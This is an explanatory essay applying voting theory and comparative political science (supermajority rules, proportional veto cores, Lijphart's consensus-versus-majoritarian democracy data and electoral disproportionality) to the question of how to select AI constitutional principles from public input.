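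Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* defends supermajority rules by pointing out that they still satisfy May's condition of anonymity, since they treat each voter identically. McGann answers that people differ in how much they like the status quo, so a rule that favours it in effect favours some of them. A stronger defence is that change can do more damage than inaction, especially where basic rights are at stake. McGann accepts that this could justify a stricter rule, but only if the threat comes from change and people know what the status quo will be. He doubts both, and notes that US senators used the filibuster, which takes a supermajority to end, to obstruct civil rights laws.

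The dispute is partly about which minorities people have in mind. Levitsky and Ziblatt, in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, observe that the US Bill of Rights protects individuals and that rules in consociational systems often protect ethnic or religious groups, while other limits on majorities protect minorities that already have considerable power. McGann discusses an early example, the American politician John C. Calhoun's theory of "concurrent majorities", under which a measure needs a majority within each class of society. Minimum-group approval with a pass mark of one half applies the same rule to opinion groups instead of classes. Calhoun was defending the slaveholding South, and McGann cites research finding that equal numbers of northern and southern states in the Senate helped give the South a veto until the 1850s.

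McGann's positive case for majority rule depends on politics continuing after the vote. An excluded party can split the winning coalition by offering some of its members better terms, and it can trade its votes on minor issues for support on vital ones. Participants who vote once on a set of statements can do neither, so choosing AI principles by majority vote lacks the protection that McGann attributes to majority rule in parliaments. His warning about the status quo still applies, however.

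### What happens when a principle fails

Rae (1975) argued that a universal right of consent is logically impossible, because people who live under collective decisions cannot all escape the authority of others. Leaving things alone is also a decision. A language model, for example, responds to users in some way whether or not its constitution covers the subject.

When a proposed principle fails, the constitution doesn't cover the matter, but the developer may have its own rule in a separate constitution or policy. If it has none, the model's behaviour depends on what it learned from its training text and from people's ratings of its answers. It is possible that nobody chose that behaviour or can describe it before users come across it.

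Suppose 60 per cent of participants want the model to give an opinion on political questions when a user asks for one, and 40 per cent want it to decline. With a two-thirds threshold, neither principle passes, so which group gets what it wants depends on whether the developer has already trained the model to answer or to decline. The same is true whenever each side has more than one third of participants.

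McGann also points out that supermajority rules protect a law's wording but not its effects. Officials and courts may reinterpret the same words, and new technology may change what they mean in practice. He argues that this strengthens whoever interprets the law, because a legislature that needs a supermajority cannot easily correct them. By analogy, a list of AI principles can stay the same while the developer retrains the model, and the model's behaviour on everything outside the list may change without a vote. Raising the pass mark to protect minorities from the majority also shortens the list, which leaves more decisions affecting both groups to the developer.

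Organisers could avoid part of this problem. They could tell participants how the model behaves now, so that participants know what will stay the same if a principle fails. Where two statements are direct opposites, organisers could have participants choose between them by simple majority, which favours neither.

### Vetoes in proportion to size

Under a supermajority threshold, only the number of opponents matters, not how strongly they object or whether they agree with one another. The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, gives every coalition of voters blocking power in proportion to its size. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as a standard for choosing one statement that represents common ground.

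To test whether a coalition can block an option x, find all the options that every member of the coalition prefers to x, and compare their share of the total with the coalition's share of the voters:

a coalition blocks x if (share of options that all its members prefer to x) > 1 − (its share of the voters)

A coalition of 30 per cent of voters can therefore block an option if its members unanimously prefer more than 70 per cent of the alternatives to it. A coalition of 5 per cent must prefer more than 95 per cent of the alternatives, while a coalition of 60 per cent need only prefer more than 40 per cent. The core consists of the options that no coalition can block.

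Suppose the 100 people from the earlier example must choose one of the ten statements. The 70 members of A rank a4 first, then a3, a2 and a1, and rank everything else lower. The 30 members of B rank the b statements first and the c statements next. They rank the a statements last, in the opposite order to A's, with a4 at the bottom. Neither group distinguishes among the c statements. Schulze's rule selects a4, because 70 people rank it first.

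Under the veto core, A can block any statement to which its members prefer more than three of the ten statements. They prefer four to each b and c statement, so A can block all of those. B can block a statement only if its members prefer more than seven others to it. They prefer nine to a4 and eight to a3, so B can block both, but they prefer exactly seven to a2, so B cannot block it. The core is therefore a1 and a2. The majority still gets one of its own statements, but not one of the two that the minority likes least. Proportional approval voting gave B a statement of its own on a list of four, whereas a veto only helps B avoid what it most dislikes.

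The core is never empty when the number of options is finite. One way to find a member is to start with one more option than there are voters and have each voter in turn strike out the remaining option they like least. Suppose a coalition could block the last option left. Each of its members struck out an option they liked no better than the last one, so the set of options they all prefer to the last one can't include any they struck out. It can't include the last option either, which leaves too few options for the coalition to meet the blocking condition.

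Chooi and colleagues adapt this procedure to a pool of statements that a language model can extend without limit, where an option's share is the probability that the model produces it. They require a coalition to exceed the blocking condition by a set margin. The number of statements and votes needed then depends on that margin, not on the size of the population. With a margin of 10 percentage points and 95 per cent certainty, their worst-case guarantees imply that about 30 random statements will include an acceptable one, but that the procedure for identifying one needs about 10,800.

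Chooi and colleagues contrast the veto core with Schulze's rule by imagining 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insult. Schulze's rule selects the insult, which beats each neutral statement head to head. The number of neutral statements makes no difference because the rule protects against clones, which is usually a strength. Under the veto core, any coalition of more than 1 per cent of voters can block the insult if all its members prefer the neutral statements.

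But the mix of statements in the pool can also work against the minority. If the pool held 99 versions of the insult and one neutral statement, a coalition would need more than 99 per cent of the voters to block an insult, while the slight majority could easily block the neutral statement. The veto core treats an objection as more reasonable the more alternatives the objectors would accept, so whoever supplies the alternatives influences the result. Chooi and colleagues accept this, and say that the source of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest, among other options, drawing a voter at random and having a language model write from that person's point of view.

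In a public-input exercise, this means that moderators' decisions affect which groups can block a statement. A group that submits many versions of its favourite idea increases its own blocking power and reduces its opponents', unless moderators merge the versions. Adding uncontroversial statements, even on unrelated subjects, makes it easier for any group to block a statement it dislikes. If Huang and colleagues' 1,002 participants had fully ranked all 275 statements, any 19 of them could have blocked a statement by all preferring the same 270 others to it.

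### Collective consent

Chooi and colleagues choose one statement, but a constitution needs several. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) use related ideas to decide which of many options a society consents to, with no limit on how many it can accept. Each person ranks or rates the options and states which are acceptable. The result is a set of permissible options, from which someone may choose later.

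Dong and colleagues give three reasons for withholding consent from an option. Too few people may accept it, it may burden a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option may be available.

The first reason leads to a pass mark, a number of approvals above which an option passes. Dong and colleagues prove that pass marks are the only rules with four properties: the verdict on an option doesn't depend on the other options, the rule treats voters alike, it treats options alike when everyone values them equally, and extra approval never hurts an option. The first two properties mean that only the number of people who approve of an option can affect its verdict. Since extra approval never hurts, there must be a number above which the option passes, and equal treatment of options makes that number the same for all of them. The theorem doesn't specify the number, so like Buchanan and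 Tullock's analysis it gives no special status to one half.

This result means that any rule that protects minorities by doing more than counting approvals must give up one of the four properties. Cross-group scores give up equal treatment of voters if the organiser defines the groups in advance, because a vote then counts differently depending on who casts it. If software finds the groups from the votes, the verdict on one statement depends on how people voted on others. The veto core also depends on the other statements in the pool. Organisers who want this kind of protection can therefore choose only which property to give up.

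For the second reason, Dong and colleagues define the disapproval veto core. It uses the same condition as the proportional veto core, but people may join a coalition to block an option only if they find it unacceptable. Without this restriction, the core can consist of a single option that nobody approves, even though almost everybody approves almost all the others. However, the restriction can let through an unpopular option when its many opponents disagree about what they would prefer.

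The approval-weighted veto core corrects this by comparing a coalition with the people who approve the option instead of with the whole electorate:

a coalition that disapproves of x blocks x if (its size ÷ number who approve x) > 1 − (share of options that all its members prefer to x)

If more people disapprove of an option than approve of it, the ratio on the left exceeds 1 and the disapprovers can block the option, whatever they would prefer instead. Every option that passes therefore has the approval of at least half. The rule stays close to proportional blocking for small minorities. A coalition of 10 per cent can block its worst 11 per cent of options even when everyone else approves of them, a coalition of 30 per cent can block its worst 43 per cent, and a coalition of 49 per cent can block its worst 96 per cent.

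With the approvals and rankings of the 100-person example, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Statements that pass |
|---|---|
| Approval by at least half | a1 to a4, c1 to c4 |
| Approval by at least two thirds | a1 to a4 |
| Disapproval veto core | a1, a2, c1 to c4 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | none |

The last result is surprising for a rule that combines minority protection with majority support. B can block even a1, because its 30 members are 43 per cent of the 70 approvers and prefer 60 per cent of the statements to it, and these figures total more than 100. The 35 members of A who reject the c statements can block them in the same way, with 70 per cent and 40 per cent. Moulin showed that a rule cannot give every coalition more than proportional blocking power without sometimes letting coalitions block every option, and the approval-weighted version gives more than proportional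 power. In a population as divided as this one, the constitution would be empty and the model's default behaviour would govern everything.

Both rules identify a coalition responsible for each option's failure, so an organiser could explain the exclusion to the people who wanted that option. The approval-weighted version has the further advantage that an extra participant who dislikes an option cannot cause it to pass, because that participant does not add to the number of approvers. Such a participant can cause it to pass under the disapproval veto core, because the electorate grows and the blocking coalition's share of it shrinks.

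The third reason suits AI principles less well. Dong and colleagues propose that when some options have unanimous approval, society should consent only to those. This makes sense when the options are rival answers to one question, but a principle about honesty does not compete with one about privacy. Unanimous approval of the first is no reason to reject the second when only a few people object to it. The veto rules have a milder form of this problem, because people must rank statements on unrelated subjects against one another. Organisers could apply the veto rules separately to each subject, if they can agree on how to divide the subjects.

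### Graded and constitutional vetoes

Power-sharing constitutions usually give vetoes to named groups, such as Belgium's two language groups. Northern Ireland, Bosnia and Lebanon have their own protections for recognised communities. Any set of people with a shared objection can use the veto core, including people whom no census or clustering algorithm would group together, so nobody has to decide in advance which divisions matter.

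Belgium's smaller language group has as much power as the larger one to block a law covered by its veto, whereas under the veto core a coalition half the size of another can block half as many options. A constitutional veto also lets a group reject one proposal after another, which gives it a reason to hold out for concessions, as Buchanan and Tullock expected of people whose consent is required. A coalition in the veto core can block only options near the bottom of its members' rankings, and at least one option always remains unblocked. The veto core therefore avoids deadlock, but it also removes the pressure on the majority to negotiate. The approval-weighted version can end in deadlock and provides no negotiations to resolve it.

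A constitutional veto such as Lijphart's mutual veto has the advantage of covering a group's vital interests however many proposals threaten them, whereas a graded veto limits how many proposals the group can block. If 30 statements in a pool of 100 would seriously harm a minority of 10 per cent, and everyone else approves of them, the minority can block only about ten, even under the approval-weighted rule.

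## Cross-national statistics: Lijphart's comparison of 36 democracies

The formulas in the last two sections determine which statements a rule adopts. Finding out whether people are better off when a majority rules or when groups share power requires evidence from places that have used each arrangement. For countries, the best-known evidence is the statistical comparison in Lijphart's *Patterns of Democracy*, which covers 36 democracies, each at least 22 years old by 2010.

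### Ten variables and two dimensions

Lijphart deduced ten institutional differences from his contrast between majoritarian and consensus democracy. They formed two clusters, although he had expected all ten to go together, so that a country with coalition governments would also tend to have, say, a strong second chamber. He calls one cluster the executives-parties dimension, because it concerns cabinets, parties, elections and interest groups. He calls the other the federal-unitary dimension, because most of its variables are typical of federal states.

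| Dimension | Variable | Majoritarian end | Consensus end | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives-parties | Cabinets | One party with a majority | Broad multiparty coalitions | 0.92 |
| | Executive and legislature | Executive dominates | Balance of power | 0.84 |
| | Parties | Two | Many | 0.91 |
| | Elections | Disproportional | PR | 0.66 |
| | Interest groups | Free competition | Coordination and compromise (corporatism) | 0.72 |
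| Federal-unitary | Levels of government | Unitary, centralised | Federal, decentralised | 0.98 |
| | Legislature | One chamber | Two equally strong, differently composed chambers | 0.72 |
| | Constitution | Simple majorities can amend it | Only extraordinary majorities can amend it | 0.60 |
| | Judicial review | Legislature has the last word on its own laws | Courts can review laws | 0.53 |
| | Central bank | Dependent on the executive | Independent | 0.61 |

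The loadings come from a factor analysis in Lijphart's *Two-Dimensional Conceptual Map* (2012). Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying quantities, or factors, that could explain the correlations among many variables. A variable's loading is its correlation with the factor, given here without its sign. Variables in the same cluster correlate fairly strongly, at 0.66 on average for the executives-parties dimension and 0.47 for the federal-unitary one. Only one of the 25 correlations between variables in different clusters is statistically significant, meaning too strong to easily attribute to chance.

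Lijphart scores each country on both dimensions by converting the five variables in each to a common scale, averaging them, and expressing the result in standard deviations from the mean of the 36 countries. Positive scores indicate consensus democracy. For 1945 to 2010, the United Kingdom scores −1.09 on the executives-parties dimension and −1.06 on the federal-unitary one, while Switzerland scores 1.72 and 1.46. Canada is majoritarian in its parties and cabinets (−1.00) but strongly federal (1.73). Israel is the reverse, with broad coalitions and very proportional elections (1.53) but a single legislative chamber and an unwritten constitution (−0.90).

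Both dimensions disperse power. On the executives-parties dimension, several parties hold it jointly and have to settle matters face to face in cabinets and committees, while on the federal-unitary dimension separate bodies each hold a part of it. Lijphart thinks "joint-power" and "divided-power" would be more accurate names, but keeps his own because they are easier to remember. The difference matters for any analogy to choosing AI principles, because nearly all his performance results concern jointly held power.

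### How the two kinds of democracy perform

In *Effective Government and Policy-Making*, Lijphart (2012) argues that quick decisions may be bad ones. He is responding to the common view that consensus democracies represent people better but majoritarian democracies govern better, because a one-party majority can decide quickly. His example is the poll tax, a disastrous local tax that Britain introduced in the 1980s. He thinks a slower debate would probably have stopped it. One-party governments may also undo each other's policies when they alternate, and a policy with broad support is easier to carry out.

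He tests the common view with regressions. These estimate how much an outcome changes with each standard deviation of consensus democracy, among countries with the same population and level of development. For violence he also controls for how divided the society is. An average consensus democracy and an average majoritarian one are about two standard deviations apart, so he doubles the estimate to get the difference between them. He applies the same method to representation and social policy in *The Quality of Democracy and a “Kinder, Gentler” Democracy* (2012). These are some of the results for the executives-parties dimension:

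| Outcome | Consensus minus majoritarian | Countries | Significance level in Lijphart's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness, 1996–2009 (−2.5 to 2.5) | +0.25 | 36 | 5% |
| Freedom from corruption, 2010 (0 to 10) | +0.95 | 35 | 5% |
| Annual consumer price inflation, 1981–2009 | −3.0 points | 26 | 5% |
| Unemployment, 1981–2009 | −3.6 points | 20 | 5% |
| Unemployment, 1991–2009 | −1.6 points | 29 | not significant |
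| Annual growth per person, 1991–2009 | −0.3 points | 31 | not significant |
| Political stability and absence of violence, 1996–2009 (−2.5 to 2.5) | +0.38 | 34 | 1% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit democracy index, 2006–10 (0 to 10) | +0.52 | 34 | 1% |
| Women's share of parliament, 2010 | +8.9 points | 36 | 1% |
| Income inequality, about 2000 (Gini index, 0 to 100) | −6.9 | 30 | 1% |
| Voter turnout, 1981–2010 | +6.4 points | 36 | 10% |
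| Satisfaction with democracy, 2005–07 | +7.8 points | 19 | 10% |

These differences remain after the controls. They would look larger without controls, but Lijphart calls the larger figures deceptive. He reports a difference of more than nine points for inequality, although his own estimate, doubled in the usual way, comes to about seven.

The two groups still overlap a good deal. New Zealand, on the majoritarian side, ties with Denmark for the least corruption in the sample. In most of the analyses, a country's level of development matters more than its type of democracy.

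Inflation was about three percentage points lower in consensus democracies on both price measures and in both periods Lijphart used, but he found no significant difference in growth, budget balances or economic freedom. Consensus democracies also had fewer riots, assassinations and similar events, and fewer deaths from domestic terrorism. He advises caution with these counts because they are hard to compare between large and small countries, and he gives more weight to expert ratings of stability and the risk of conflict.

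Lijphart values women's representation in itself and also uses it as an indirect measure of how well a system represents minorities, because ethnic and religious minorities differ too much between countries to compare. This measure is debatable because women are about half of the population and vote for every party, and Lijphart notes that gender quotas account for part of the rise in their share of seats. A system could elect many women and still exclude a small group with unpopular opinions, the kind of minority most at risk when people vote on AI principles.

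When Lijphart controls for compulsory voting and how often countries hold elections, the turnout advantage of consensus democracies rises to more than seven percentage points and is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Adjusting for the frequency of elections matters because Switzerland, his clearest consensus democracy, holds votes very often and has the lowest turnout of the 36 countries, at 38 per cent.

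Satisfaction with democracy is closer to what an organiser of public input might hope to improve, but the evidence on it is weak. In earlier surveys of 17 countries, from 1995 and 1996, satisfaction was about 13 points higher in consensus democracies than in majoritarian ones, again significant only at the 10 per cent level. That figure leaves out Italy, a consensus democracy where 19 per cent of people were satisfied. With Italy included, the difference is not significant even at that level.

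Lijphart also found that consensus democracies have what he calls "kinder, gentler" policies. They spend about 4.75 percentage points more of national income on social welfare than majoritarian ones, imprison almost 60 fewer people per 100,000, and give more foreign aid. Whether these differences count as better performance depends on a person's politics, as he partly acknowledges.

Lijphart then repeated all the regressions for the federal-unitary dimension, which combines federalism, second chambers, rigid constitutions, judicial review and independent central banks. With a few slight exceptions, the effects on how well these countries did were weak and insignificant, and they pointed in both directions.

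Lijphart considers it settled that majoritarian democracies do not govern better than consensus democracies, but he does not think he has proved that consensus democracies govern better in every respect. In *Conclusions and Recommendations*, Lijphart (2012) goes further. He writes that there is no trade-off between effective government and good representation, and he recommends consensus institutions to countries writing a constitution.

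### How firm the results are

Lijphart judges significance by a one-tailed test, which counts a difference only in the predicted direction and is therefore easier to pass. He did predict beforehand that consensus democracies would do better. But the common view was that majoritarian democracies govern better, so a two-tailed test, which allows for a difference in either direction, seems fairer for the results on governing.

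The two chapters contain 49 measures. Of these, 48 favour consensus democracies, and 34 of those results are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in the one-tailed test. Only 20 remain significant in a two-tailed test calculated from Lijphart's published t-values and numbers of countries. Eleven of the 20 are among his 19 measures of democratic quality, including women's seats in parliament and income equality. Only four of the 17 measures of governing and the economy remain significant, and all four are versions of the inflation rate.

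The measures also overlap, so 48 out of 49 is weaker evidence than it seems. Six of them are the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index and its five parts. One of those parts includes women's representation in parliament, which Lijphart also uses as a separate measure.

With so few countries, one extreme case can decide a result, so Lijphart left such cases out. This is reasonable practice, but it means that his findings on inflation and violence describe consensus democracies without the ones that had the worst records. For inflation he removed Israel, where prices rose by almost 400 per cent in 1984, and Uruguay, where inflation passed 100 per cent in 1990 and 1991. Both are on the consensus side of the executives-parties dimension. For violence he removed India and Israel, also both on the consensus side, and for some measures Britain, because of Northern Ireland. Other exclusions,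 such as those of Norway's large budget surpluses and the exceptional US prison population, probably worked against his case.

Anderson (2001) and Armingeon (2002) repeated parts of the analysis from the book's first edition, covering the economy and the quality of democracy, and did not find support for Lijphart's claims. The figures above come from the 2012 edition, which has newer data.

### Whether the two dimensions exist elsewhere

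Coppedge (2018), in *Rethinking Consensus vs. Majoritarian Democracy*, tried to measure Lijphart's two dimensions without his data, using similar indicators mostly from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a large international database on political institutions. He found three or four dimensions instead of two, and they changed with the sample of countries. Studying other countries or periods requires such substitute indicators, so Coppedge concludes that the concepts are not generally useful. He thinks researchers can still build simple indices of narrower, related concepts.

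Earlier studies had suggested the same. Vatter (2009), in *Lijphart expanded*, updated the data for 23 wealthy democracies, added referendums and other forms of direct democracy, and found three dimensions. Fortin, in *Patterns of Democracy? Counterevidence from Nineteen Post-Communist Countries*, tested Lijphart's claims in a region his sample leaves out. Shikano (2006) drew repeated random samples from Lijphart's own data and found the results too unstable to support two dimensions.

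The best recent defence of Lijphart's scheme, Bernauer and Vatter's *Power concentration and power diffusion*, covers part of it. It uses four dimensions (proportional, decentral, presidential and direct), the first of which closely resembles Lijphart's executives-parties dimension. Their 2019 book had extended the sample to 61 countries, and they have since extended the data to 2022. Proportional elections, many parties and coalition cabinets still tend to occur together. This finding doesn't depend on Lijphart's own coding, because they take those indicators from separate databases of elections and governments.

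Bernauer and Vatter assume four dimensions and estimate how well each indicator reflects its own dimension, so their results cannot establish that four is the right number. The results are therefore compatible with much of what Coppedge found. Elections, parties and cabinets form a real cluster, while the larger scheme depends on the choice of indicators and countries. So an analogy with AI principles has to compare a selection rule with a particular institution, such as PR or a coalition cabinet, rather than with "consensus democracy" as a whole.

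Bernauer and Vatter also find that countries have grown more alike since 1990, mostly by moving towards more proportional power-sharing, although European Union members have recently moved somewhat the other way. Smaller differences between countries will make the effects of those differences harder to detect.

### Rules and the behaviour that follows from them

Taagepera (2003), in *Arend Lijphart's dimensions of democracy*, separates inputs, which institutional designers can set, from outputs, which result from what voters and politicians then do. The federal-unitary variables are mostly inputs, since a constitution can create a second chamber or an independent central bank. The executives-parties variables are mostly outputs, because no constitution can fix how many parties win seats or how long a cabinet lasts. These variables correlate strongly largely because one leads to another.

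Together with Lijphart's results, this is discouraging for anyone who hopes to design a better democracy, because the institutions that can be written into law made almost no difference to performance, and the variables that were associated with better performance cannot be designed directly.

Lijphart answers that designers can choose PR and parliamentary government, and that countries with both nearly always end up on the consensus side. He counts six exceptions among the 36. Greece, Malta and Spain have both but lie on the majoritarian side, while India, Mauritius and Uruguay lie on the consensus side without having both. New Zealand comes closest to an experiment. After it adopted PR in 1996, it had more parties, more coalition and minority cabinets, and a less dominant executive. Its average for 1981 to 2010 was still slightly majoritarian (−0.17), but that period includes 15 years before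 the reform. So rules can change behaviour, but slowly and through parties that compete in repeated elections.

Armingeon and Ganghof object that Lijphart mixes institutions and behaviour in one index. Ganghof describes the executives-parties dimension as a causal chain from the electoral system through the parties to the cabinet, and the federal-unitary dimension as a collection of actors who can block decisions. Averaging the steps in that chain treats causes and their effects as if they were separate evidence.

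*Democratic Inclusiveness* (Ganghof 2010) uses Lijphart's original data to argue that broad cabinets belong in neither of his two dimensions. They are most common where there are many parties and strong veto points in the legislature, such as a powerful second chamber. Broad coalitions have drawbacks for the parties in them, which gives parties a reason to avoid creating such veto points, especially in parliamentary systems. Ganghof therefore doubts that Lijphart's favourite combination, a parliamentary system with a very inclusive cabinet, would last.

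Ganghof and Eppner (2017), in *Patterns of accountability and representation*, go further and argue that the executives-parties dimension cannot explain democratic performance at all. One difficulty is that an average of five variables doesn't show which one matters. If consensus democracies elect more women, the cause could be PR alone, coalition government, or something else that usually accompanies them. Studies of electoral systems can better isolate the effect of PR.

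Corporatism, in which governments, employers and trade unions negotiate economic policy, is the hardest of the five variables to place. It fits statistically, with a loading of 0.72, but Lijphart concedes that nothing structural links it to the other four, and thinks a shared culture is the most likely explanation. Taagepera also finds that interest groups fit the dimension better empirically than logically. Bernauer and Vatter leave interest groups out of their proportional dimension.

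This matters most for the economic results. Unions and employers who negotiate together can restrain wages and prices directly, whatever the electoral system. Some of the lower inflation in consensus democracies may therefore come from wage bargaining rather than from how they elect parliaments or form cabinets.

### Institutions or culture

Lijphart finds that a British political heritage and the depth of social divisions together account for 32 per cent of the variation on the executives-parties dimension, with heritage the stronger of the two. Britain and many of its former colonies are majoritarian, including the four Caribbean countries in the sample, while most of continental Europe is on the consensus side. His regressions control for population and development but not for British heritage. Some of the difference he attributes to institutions may therefore come from other differences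 between continental Europe and former British colonies.

Social divisions, by contrast, may strengthen Lijphart's case. Of the 17 countries he classes as divided or partly divided, 11 are on the consensus side. If his classification is sound and divisions make a country harder to govern, consensus democracies did well despite a harder task.

Culture is a more serious problem. Lijphart himself finds it more plausible that a consensual, community-minded culture produces both consensus institutions and gentler policies than that the institutions produce the policies. The same explanation could apply to other outcomes, such as income equality or satisfaction with democracy. Where people already trust one another, it may be easier both to form coalitions and to govern well.

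Lijphart replies that culture and institutions influence each other. Switzerland fought five civil wars between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries and Austria fought one in 1934, so their habits of compromise are not ancient, and consensus institutions may have helped to form them. He adds that Belgium, India and Israel have consensus institutions without consensual cultures. Lijphart (1998) had likewise compared cases in which different explanations worked best, and argued against favouring either cultural or structural explanations in general.

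India and Israel have the institutions without the culture, so they could help separate the two explanations, but Lijphart removed them from the analysis of violence because their records were so bad. Their violence doesn't prove that power-sharing fails, since both might have been more violent without it, and Israel's domestic violence is hard to separate from its international conflicts. But without these two countries, the analysis offers little help in telling the effect of institutions from that of culture.

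Comparing each country with its own past would be a better test, because much of its culture would stay the same. But none of the 27 countries that Lijphart could follow both before and after 1981 changed from clearly majoritarian to clearly consensual, or the reverse.

### What carries over to a selection rule

Even if consensus institutions caused all these differences, most selection rules would not reproduce those institutions. A proportional rule for choosing statements corresponds to one of the five executives-parties variables, the proportionality of elections, which has the lowest loading of the five. It creates no parties or cabinet. A cross-group threshold corresponds to none of the five, since it involves neither proportional shares nor bargaining. Its closest match among all ten variables is the extraordinary majority that a rigid constitution requires for amendments, which belongs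 to the dimension with almost no measurable effects.

In Ganghof's account, parties form broad coalitions where strong veto points leave them little choice, and they then negotiate a common programme. Opinion groups can come close to vetoing a statement under a cross-group score, but they have no leaders to negotiate with.

Lijphart's reasons for expecting good results also depend on decision-making that continues over time. Slower debate prevents mistakes, coalitions keep policy steady when governments change, and the groups that agreed to a policy help carry it out. Bernauer and Vatter assume, but do not measure, that sharing power works by encouraging deliberation. A single round of votes on short statements includes none of these processes. An exercise in which delegates from different opinion groups met to revise the list, and met again after seeing how the model behaved, would come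 much closer to what the data measure.

The outcomes Lijphart measures, such as inflation and turnout, don't transfer well to a list of principles either. The nearest equivalents are whether minorities find their views on the list and whether people accept the result. Lijphart relies mainly on the share of women in office to measure how well minorities are represented, and on two surveys of fewer than 20 countries each to measure acceptance. Neither gives an organiser grounds to predict that participants would be more satisfied with a cross-group list than with a majority list.

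The evidence is more useful against one argument for majority selection, that inclusive procedures always reduce effectiveness, as people have long said of coalition governments. In Lijphart's 36 countries, none of the 17 measures of governing and the economy significantly favours majoritarian democracies, even under the stricter test. An organiser who prefers the majority's list needs a different reason, such as May's argument for treating both sides of a question alike.

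## Election studies: representation against stability and accountability

Many scholars study electoral rules on their own rather than as one part of an index like Lijphart's. They ask how closely each party's share of seats matches its share of votes, and whether proportional representation makes governments less stable or harder for voters to hold accountable.

### From votes to seats

Disproportionality is the gap between the parties' shares of the votes and their shares of the seats. Gallagher (1991), in *Proportionality, Disproportionality and Electoral Systems*, introduced the standard measure:

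index = √(½ × the sum, over all parties, of (vote share − seat share)²)

The index runs from 0 to 100 when shares are in per cent. The British election of July 2024, in which 650 districts each elected one member by plurality, illustrates how it works. The vote and seat figures come from *Election for British House of Commons*, a results page kept by IFES, an organisation that supports elections worldwide.

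| Party | Votes (%) | Seats (%) | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 33.7 | 63.2 | +29.5 | 872.1 |
| Conservative | 23.7 | 18.6 | −5.1 | 25.9 |
| Reform UK | 14.3 | 0.8 | −13.5 | 182.9 |
| Liberal Democrats | 12.2 | 11.1 | −1.1 | 1.3 |
| Green | 6.4 | 0.6 | −5.8 | 33.4 |
| Others (squared one by one) | 9.7 | 5.7 | | 2.5 |

The squares add up to 1,118. Half of that is 559, and its square root is 23.6. Europe Elects (2024), a site that tracks polls and elections, gives 24.0, the highest since at least the Second World War. The index was 20.6 in 1983 and 11.8 in 2019, and no other national parliament in Europe scores above 13.

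In the 2024 UK general election, Labour doubled its seats, from 202 to 411, while its vote rose only from 32.1 to 33.7 per cent. Miori and Green, in *The Most Disproportionate UK Election*, give three reasons. Labour and Liberal Democrat supporters voted tactically for whichever party could win locally, Reform UK divided the right and so lowered the share Labour needed to win, and Labour did especially well in Scotland. A party's seats depend on where its votes are as well as how many it has. Reform UK won more votes than the Liberal Democrats but took five seats to their 72.

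Plurality voting in districts can give the most seats to the party that came second in votes. In New Zealand, the National Party won the 1978 and 1981 elections with fewer votes than Labour, which helped build support for the country's later change to PR. In *Can Proportional Representation Lead to Better Governance?*, Carey and Pocasangre (2024) list similar reversals in Britain, Canada and the United States and call them nearly impossible under PR. They advocate PR for the US House of Representatives but also report findings that do not favour it.

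A plain count of approvals has no districts, so it cannot rank a less popular statement above a more popular one, but its results can still be very disproportionate. In the 100-person example, the majority list gave all four places to group A, which had 70 per cent of the participants. That scores 30 on Gallagher's index, worse than Britain's record. The proportional list, with three places for A and one for B, scores 5. The index does not apply to the cross-group list, because the statements on it belong to neither group.

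Supporters of proportionality have to decide what they mean by it. Gallagher argues that the main PR methods embody different ideas of proportionality, and that each implies its own index. *Proportional representation primer* (Kaminski, 2026) gives an example with ten seats and three parties that win 60.5, 24.5 and 15 per cent of the votes. The largest-remainder method, which rounds each party's exact share down and gives leftover seats to the largest fractions, divides the seats 6–2–2. The d'Hondt method divides them 7–2–1. The first division is more proportional on Gallagher's index, where lower is better, scoring 4.8 against 8.2. But it gives the smallest party a third more than its share, while under d'Hondt no party gets more than about a sixth above its share. Proportional approval voting matches d'Hondt when people vote in blocs, so it slightly favours large groups.

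Scholars also need to count parties in a way that gives little weight to tiny ones. The effective number of parties does this:

effective number = 1 ÷ (the sum of the squared shares)

Four equal parties count as 4 effective parties, and one dominant party with a few tiny rivals counts as little more than 1. On the figures above, British voters in 2024 split their votes among about 4.8 effective parties but elected a parliament with 2.2.

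### District magnitude and Duverger's two effects

Much of the difference between electoral systems comes from district magnitude, the number of seats each district fills. According to *How proportional are electoral systems?* (Bochsler, Hänni and Grofman, 2024), a party in a district with m seats is certain to win a seat under the d'Hondt method once its share of the vote passes 1/(m + 1). This threshold is a half with one seat, a sixth with five and a twentieth with 19.

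The French political scientist Maurice Duverger described two ways in which districts with few seats hold down the number of parties. The mechanical effect is that in a one-seat district, every party but the winner gets nothing for its votes. The psychological effect is that people anticipate this, so supporters of a small party switch to a larger one that can win, and politicians stop investing in parties without prospects. Kaminski adds that parties also coordinate. In France's 2024 legislative elections, two alliances withdrew candidates to help each other and so defeated the National Rally, the early favourite.

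Duverger expected plurality voting to produce two parties and proportional representation (PR) to produce more. The tendency is real, but Bormann and Golder stress in *Elections, Electoral Systems, and Electoral Integrity* that his logic holds only within a district and that the number of parties also depends on how diverse the society is. India and Britain have several parties despite plurality voting. Causation may also run the other way, because countries that already have many parties tend to choose PR.

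Statement-selection rules have a mechanical effect, as the index of 30 shows, but lack most of the psychological effect. A voter who supports a small party gives up the chance to support a large one, whereas a participant can approve both a statement that is likely to be selected and one that is not. Participants may also not know the rule. An organiser who applies a plurality-like rule to statements therefore excludes small groups without the adjustments that voters and parties make to soften that exclusion in elections.

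### Most of the gain comes early

Carey and Hix (2011), in *The Electoral Sweet Spot*, asked whether a country must give up as much accountability as it gains in representation. They studied 609 elections in 81 democracies between 1945 and 2006 and classified each country by its median district. Average disproportionality fell steeply at first and then levelled off:

| Seats in the median district | Average disproportionality |
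|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 |
| 4 to 6 | 5.3 |
| 7 to 10 | 4.6 |
| 11 to 20 | 3.5 |
| More than 20 | 3.0 |

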